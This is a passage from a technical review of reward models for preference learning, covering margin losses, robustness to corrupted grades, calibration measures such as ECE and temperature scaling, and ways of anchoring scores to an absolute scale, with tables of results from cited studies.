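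Labellers can be asked which of two preferences is stronger. This removes the need to decide how many points "much better" is worth, and labellers don't have to agree on where one grade ends and the next begins. But a labeller may still call a preference stronger when they are only more certain of it, and each comparison requires reading four responses instead of two.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea in DPO on UltraFeedback, where language models had scored every response. They used the scores to label which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the scores. One version compared each preference with the same number of weaker ones. The other compared preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. The table gives averages over six training runs of a three-billion-parameter model, with win rates judged by a reward model.

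| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, equal shares | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

This experiment has the control that the Llama 2 experiment lacked, a uniform margin of 1 on every pair. Margins that followed the score difference beat it by 6 points, which suggests that the size of a difference carries useful information. But the uniform margin may not equal the average score difference, so part of the advantage may come from larger margins. Random comparisons did about as well as the exact score differences, with a lead of 1.1 points that is no larger than the reported uncertainty of either figure.

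The most accurate model didn't write the best responses. The version with equal shares was right far more often on weak preferences but less often on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it fitted noise in the weak preferences.

A repeat of the test used GPT-4.1-mini as the labeller on 5,000 preferences. Random comparisons won 65% against plain DPO, and margins from the scores won 58%, though accuracy was no higher than plain DPO's. No people compared preferences in either test, so it is unknown whether human raters would find comparing easier than grading, or do it more consistently.

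### Margins from the model's own probabilities

A reward model can also compute a margin without any label of strength. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, an earlier version of *Act-Adaptive Margin*, kept the part of the language model that predicts text alongside the part that gives the score. The margin is the log-probability that the model assigns to the preferred response minus the log-probability that it assigns to the rejected one:

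$$m = \ln p(\text{winner}) - \ln p(\text{loser})$$

The margin is large if the model is much more likely to write the winner than the loser, and negative if it is more likely to write the loser. With a negative margin, the loss pushes the pair's scores apart less strongly than the plain loss would. Fang and colleagues interpret the margin as the model's confidence that the label is right, so this method measures how clear the difference is rather than how large. As written, the formula also adds up log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so a long losing response gets a larger margin than a short one of the same quality.

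The method was tested on role-playing, where an assistant imitates a character from a film or novel and experts judge the result. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human choices, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar characters.

| Reward model | Faithful to the character's background | Attractive as a character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the computed margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
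| Margin, plus continued training on text | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| The same, plus extra pairs labelled by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Adding the margin alone raised accuracy by 8.5 and 6.4 points, far more than the half-point that Meta reported for graded margins. But the plain model scored only 50.8% and 52.0% on unfamiliar characters, hardly better than guessing, so there was more room for improvement than on a typical benchmark. Because the training data had no human grades, the experiment can't show whether a computed margin is better than one that raters supply.

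### Shifted grades and random grades

If the exact strength of a grade mattered much for ranking, training on wrong strengths should make a model noticeably worse at it. In the earlier RewardBench results, moving grades one level up or down barely changed the scores of the symmetric model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2. They also tried replacing grades with ones picked at random from all seven. This can change which response wins, because three of the seven grades favour the other response. The last column gives the expected share of preferences whose winner changes.

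| Grades corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RM-Bench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | Winners reversed by randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 43% |

Shifted grades did little harm on RM-Bench either. With random grades, accuracy fell steadily and ended near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

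Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb the shifts, which they call systematic. That seems doubtful, because each shift goes up or down at random, leaving no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that a shift of one level never reverses a winner. "Slightly better" can become a tie or "better", but not a preference for the other response. Randomising labels reverses many winners, and the scores fall as reversals increase. On this evidence, the ranking depends mostly on which response won.

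Ranking benchmarks are a poor way to tell whether raters meant a large difference or a clear one, because even much bigger changes to the grades barely affect the results. The tests also don't cover a consistent bias on only some of the prompts, like the one HelpSteer3 may contain.

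## Whether the scores are calibrated

Ranking benchmarks test only which response scores higher, so a reward model can do well on them even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size. Calibration tests check the size of the gaps. Graded labels might help a developer predict win rates or other people's grades, but they can't establish what a single score means.

### Testing a win probability

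The usual test sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{predicted}_b - \text{observed}_b\right|$$

Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response an 80% chance of being preferred on 100 pairs and is right on 72, and gives a 60% chance on another 100 and is right on 58. The two bins are off by 8 and 2 points, so the ECE is their average, 5 points.

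Preference datasets store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response, so the event "chosen beats rejected" happens every time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that a naive calibration test on such data gives zero error only to a model that is certain and right about every pair. If 75% of raters prefer A and the model correctly predicts that, the error is still 37.5 percentage points. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues avoid this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) by using the probability of whichever response the model favours. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead enters every pair twice, once in each order. Both methods give the same number if the bins are placed symmetrically around 50%.

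LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model on pairs of summaries. It picked the better summary 72.3% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.5 points. When they translated the summaries into other languages but left the original posts in English, accuracy fell to 65.7% and the ECE rose to 20.0 points. They also changed words in the summaries at random. A few changes lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean text. A reward model that gives nearly every pair a 50% chance can have a low ECE and still be useless for ranking.

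A low ECE doesn't show that the data is good either. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, adding label noise to UltraFeedback lowered the ECE on RewardBench pairs. Wrong labels keep score gaps small, much as ties did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Calibration and accuracy tend to go together. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, which has four candidate responses per prompt. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four responses, so that a response's chance of being best is $e^{s}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all the candidates. The best-calibrated models were mostly accurate ones. Calibration and accuracy matched most closely for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and least closely for maths and for following precise instructions, where a small slip makes a whole answer wrong.

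That test measures confidence in a benchmark's correct answer, not the share of people who would prefer it. Thies and colleagues also prove that, in general, good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on the top choice among several, which best-of-N sampling depends on.

### Rescaling the gaps

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number, $T$. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that score the steps of a solution, describes choosing $T$ to minimise a calibration measure on held-out data. With $T = 2$, a score gap of 2.20 implies a 75% win rate instead of 90%.

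Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$, which leaves rankings unchanged. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $T$, because the odds of A over B depend on $(s_A - s_B)/(T\beta)$. A developer who has tuned $\beta$ has therefore already chosen a temperature implicitly.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, so that the average prediction in each step matches the observed rate. It can correct gaps that are too wide in one region and about right in another, but the corrected gaps may no longer come from any set of scores. Suppose A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and A leads C by 2. If the fitted curve turns a gap of 1 into 0.5 and a gap of 2 into 1.8, the corrected gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 1, but the corrected gap from A to C is 1.8. Only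 a straight-line rescaling keeps the gaps consistent, so a curved correction gives better probabilities for pairs but no better rewards for single responses.

Neither repair fixes a reward model's tendency to overrate a particular language model's answers. *CHARM: Calibrating Reward Models With Chatbot Arena Scores* (2025) addresses this bias by adding a constant to the scores of all that model's answers. The constant is chosen so that the model's average predicted win rate against a reference model matches the rate implied by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. For example, if the language model is 70 Elo points ahead of the reference model, the target is 60%.

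### Reading a margin-trained score as a probability

A margin widens the fitted gap for any majority, so the plain logistic formula gives the wrong win rate. If every vote carries the same margin $m$, the earlier balance of forces can be solved for the odds $\rho$ that raters choose the leading response:

$$\rho = \frac{e^s\,(e^s + e^m)}{e^{s+m} + 1}$$

The table applies this to three gaps, assuming an ideal fit.

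| Fitted gap | Win rate if trained with no margin | With a margin of 1 | With a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 58% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 79% |

Temperature scaling can't undo this distortion, because the margin stretches small score gaps proportionally more than large ones. With a margin of 3, a temperature of 3.36 returns a 75% majority to 75%, but it turns a 55% majority into 61% and a 90% majority into 82%.

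Fitting a curve to held-out votes improves calibration. But with graded margins, even the best curve is right only on average, because different mixtures of grades can produce the same gap. A gap of 1.55 corresponds to a 55% majority if every vote had a margin of 3, and to a 72% majority if every vote had a margin of 1. The reward model returns only the gap, which doesn't identify the mixture.

These figures are calculations, not measurements. The margin experiments by Meta, by Wang and colleagues, and by Afsharrad and colleagues compared ranking accuracy, so they don't show how large the distortion is in a trained reward model. Meta's calibration plot for Llama 2 doesn't show this either, because it compares single scores with ratings.

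### Matching the spread of votes

A low ECE shows that predictions are right on average within each bin, but the model may still fail to distinguish divisive pairs from clear ones. A bin at 75% might contain pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs on which raters split evenly, and still have the right share of wins. Detecting this requires several votes on each pair.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes this approach with language models that act as judges and write out a probability. The judges learned by one of two methods, each using 50,000 votes. In supervised training, each of 5,000 prompts had ten votes, and the judge learned to write the share for the second response. In reinforcement learning, each of 50,000 prompts had one vote, and the judge received a reward of $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $p$ is its stated probability and $y$ is the vote, recorded as 1 or 0.

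That reward encourages honest probabilities even though each vote is only a win or a loss. If 75% of raters prefer a response, a judge's average reward is highest, at 0.8125, when it writes 0.75. If it writes 1, its average reward is 0.75.

The table shows results on 1,000 test prompts with ten votes each. The last two columns give the mean squared error between the predicted probability and the actual share of votes.

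| Method | ECE, Gemma | ECE, Qwen | Squared error, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's own probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per prompt | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.089 |

For Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE and adds almost no computation. Training with the squared-error reward came closer to the votes on individual pairs and agreed with the majority more often (87.1% against 80.7%), but its squared error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Sampling error from ten votes would by itself produce a typical miss of at most about 16 points.

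The one-vote design did better on both models, which fits the earlier advice to spend a training budget on more pairs. But the training method also differed between the designs, so the extra prompts may not explain all of the improvement. A larger limitation is that the training votes and the main test votes came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, which may not disagree in the way people do.

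### Predicting the grade

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether a developer could train with a simpler loss than their ordinal one and add the thresholds afterwards. They trained models with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses on HelpSteer2, froze them, and fitted six thresholds to the score gaps on the training pairs. The table gives the results on 448 test pairs. I added the bottom row, for a predictor that always answers "no preference", and calculated it from the overall mix of grades in HelpSteer2-Preference.

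| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades | Average miss, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned with the scores | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin loss, thresholds added | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds added | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Always "no preference" | about 22% | about 55% | about 83% | about 1.4 |

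Learning the thresholds together with the scores roughly doubled the share of grades predicted exactly. But if the test pairs have the usual mix of grades, all three models with added thresholds did worse on every measure than always predicting the same grade, which suggests that adding thresholds is a poor way to fix the calibration.

The repair has two weaknesses. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same pairs that had trained the scores, where the score gaps look more reliable than they are. The margin model's predictions were within one grade on 77.8% of those pairs, but on 48.7% of new ones. They also fixed the noise scale at one, so the fit could not shrink score gaps that were too wide. Fitting thresholds and a temperature on held-out pairs would be a fairer test. The model with jointly learned thresholds also used the training pairs and still generalised far better,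 so joint training may well have a real advantage, though this experiment doesn't show how large it is.

The same paper also gives much higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade on validation data, but these lack the matched comparison that the 29.7% and 72.5% have. They come from a model trained on HelpSteer3, while the 448 pairs come from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 is much larger, and most of its grades lie near −2 and 2, so a model that picks the winner and answers "better" will often be exactly right.

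Hit rates don't test whether the predicted probabilities are right. To test that, one could take all the pairs given about a 30% chance of "much better" and check whether about 30% of them received that grade. Each pair needs only one grade. With 45 pairs in a group, the observed share has a standard error of about 7 points, so 448 pairs would give a rough answer.

Even this test can miss errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of two kinds of weather forecast that both put the chance of rain at 30%, when it rains on 20% of the days with one forecast and 40% of the days with the other. Pooled together, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. Pooling could hide similar errors in a reward model's scores if raters use "much better" differently for two groups of prompts.

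### The size of the errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their ordinal model is much better calibrated than a plain Bradley-Terry model because its mistakes are smaller. When a model scored the wrong response higher on RewardBench, they recorded by how much. The average was 3.827 for the plain model and 0.501 for the ordinal one. The plain model's worst errors reached about 20, while the ordinal model's stayed below about 2.5.

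The two numbers may be on different scales. The ordinal loss penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small, and the plain model has no similar penalty. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would lower its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A model that gave every pair a gap of 0.01 would have an even lower average error.

The difference in raw scores matters when they are read as probabilities. When the models prefer the wrong response, the plain model's gap of 3.8 implies 98% confidence, while the ordinal model's gap of 0.5 implies 62%. Anyone who uses the plain model's scores without rescaling them will get some confident mistakes. Showing that the ordinal loss itself produces better-calibrated models would require fitting a temperature to each model, or at least reporting the gaps on pairs that each model ranked correctly, but the paper reports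 gaps only for the errors.

### What a single score means

Margins, weights, soft labels and thresholds all act on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount. Grades might help set the scale of the scores, if raters use the grade words the same way on every prompt, but they can't set the zero point.

The best model in HelpSteer2-Preference, a pairwise model, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.654, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be a chosen response as a rejected one. The regression model that Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness ratings typically gives scores between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). They recommend the regression model for filtering data by an absolute cut-off, and the pairwise model only for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

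The wide range comes from a model that Wang and colleagues had changed after training. They moved its weights about 50% further in the direction that training had taken them, which probably stretched the scores. More importantly, this pairwise model had started out as the 0-to-4 regression model. Pairwise training improved its ranking, but its scores no longer had their original meaning on the 0-to-4 scale.

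Even moderate scores can mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and plotted each score against the response's rank. If a given score corresponded to the same rank on every prompt, all the prompts would follow the same line, but most departed from it by different amounts. A developer could replace each score with its rank, but the best of 100 bad answers would then get the same value as the best of 100 good ones.

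### Ratings as anchors

Giving a score an absolute meaning requires information from outside the comparison. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues took it from the paintings that experts had rated most consistently. After each round of Elo updates, they moved each of these anchors part of the way back towards the value that its rating called for. They then converted each painting's Elo value $q$ to a five-point score with

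$$1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the anchors. An independent method based on Bradley-Terry with ties, given the same anchors, agreed with the Elo result on 98.5% of pairs. That agreement shows that the method of fitting hardly matters. It doesn't show that the anchors are right, and Zhao and colleagues describe the scale as one that their experts agreed on, not a universal one.

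The design is awkward to apply to chat. The experts had compared every painting with many others, so a few anchors could set the scale for a whole category. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt and no comparisons between prompts, so every prompt would need its own anchor, which is nearly the same as rating every response.

### Quality levels as anchors

A cheaper label is a coarse quality level for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a model that spreads its belief about a response over a fixed set of whole-number ratings. The chance that A beats B is then

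$$\sum_k P(A \text{ is rated } k)\;P(B \text{ is rated below } k)$$

A bounded scale does not by itself give the scores a fixed meaning. With preferences alone, this loss pushes every winner towards the highest rating and every loser towards the lowest, so a good answer that lost to a better one ends up with a rating near the bottom. Labelling responses good, normal or bad fixes this, because the model can then be trained to keep each response's score within the matching third of the scale while still ranking the pair correctly. The method also works with pairs without quality labels.

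The quality labels hardly changed ranking accuracy. Averaged across four benchmarks, it went from 70.4% to 70.3% for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 73.8% for the largest model. The paper also reports that the spread of the scores reflects absolute quality as well as relative rank. Accuracy can't confirm this, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

The formula also leaves out ties. If two responses each have an even chance of being rated 5 or 6, each wins with probability 0.25, and they tie with probability 0.5. As with the margin loss, the two win probabilities don't sum to one, so someone has to decide how to split the remainder before reading the result as a win rate.

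### Shared questions as anchors

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, borrow a method from educational testing, where students who sit different exams can be placed on one scale if the exams share some questions. Their task was search. A language-model judge compared the documents found for each query, which gave Bradley-Terry scores within that query. The judge also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether it was on topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. The chance of a yes to question $c$ is

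$$\sigma\big(\gamma_c\,(\tau\theta + \alpha - \beta_c)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the document's Bradley-Terry score, $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the question and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates documents. These two question values are the same for all queries. Each query has its own $\alpha$, which fixes its zero, and its own $\tau$, which fixes its unit. The calibrated score is $\tau\theta + \alpha$. Because $\tau$ is positive, the order of documents within a query never changes.

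The question "Does it directly answer the question?" had a difficulty of 0.71 in the main test, so a document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has an even chance of passing it on any query. The middle 90% of queries had values of $\tau$ from 0.86 to 2.72, so the same raw gap could represent three times as much relevance on one query as on another.

The ECE against the judge's own answers fell from 0.371, for a logistic function of the raw scores, to 0.017. The 0.371 is a weak baseline because the raw scores were never meant to predict those answers. Better evidence comes from 46 human annotators, who graded documents without seeing any scores. The ECE against their grades was 0.054, and the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

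The method works only if a question is equally hard to satisfy on every prompt. This held fairly well for search, where question values fitted on other datasets predicted the answers on a new one much better than simple pass rates did. Chat prompts vary more. "Directly answers the question" suits a query about tax law but is hard to apply to a request for a poem, and a rubric for an assistant would need questions that fit both.
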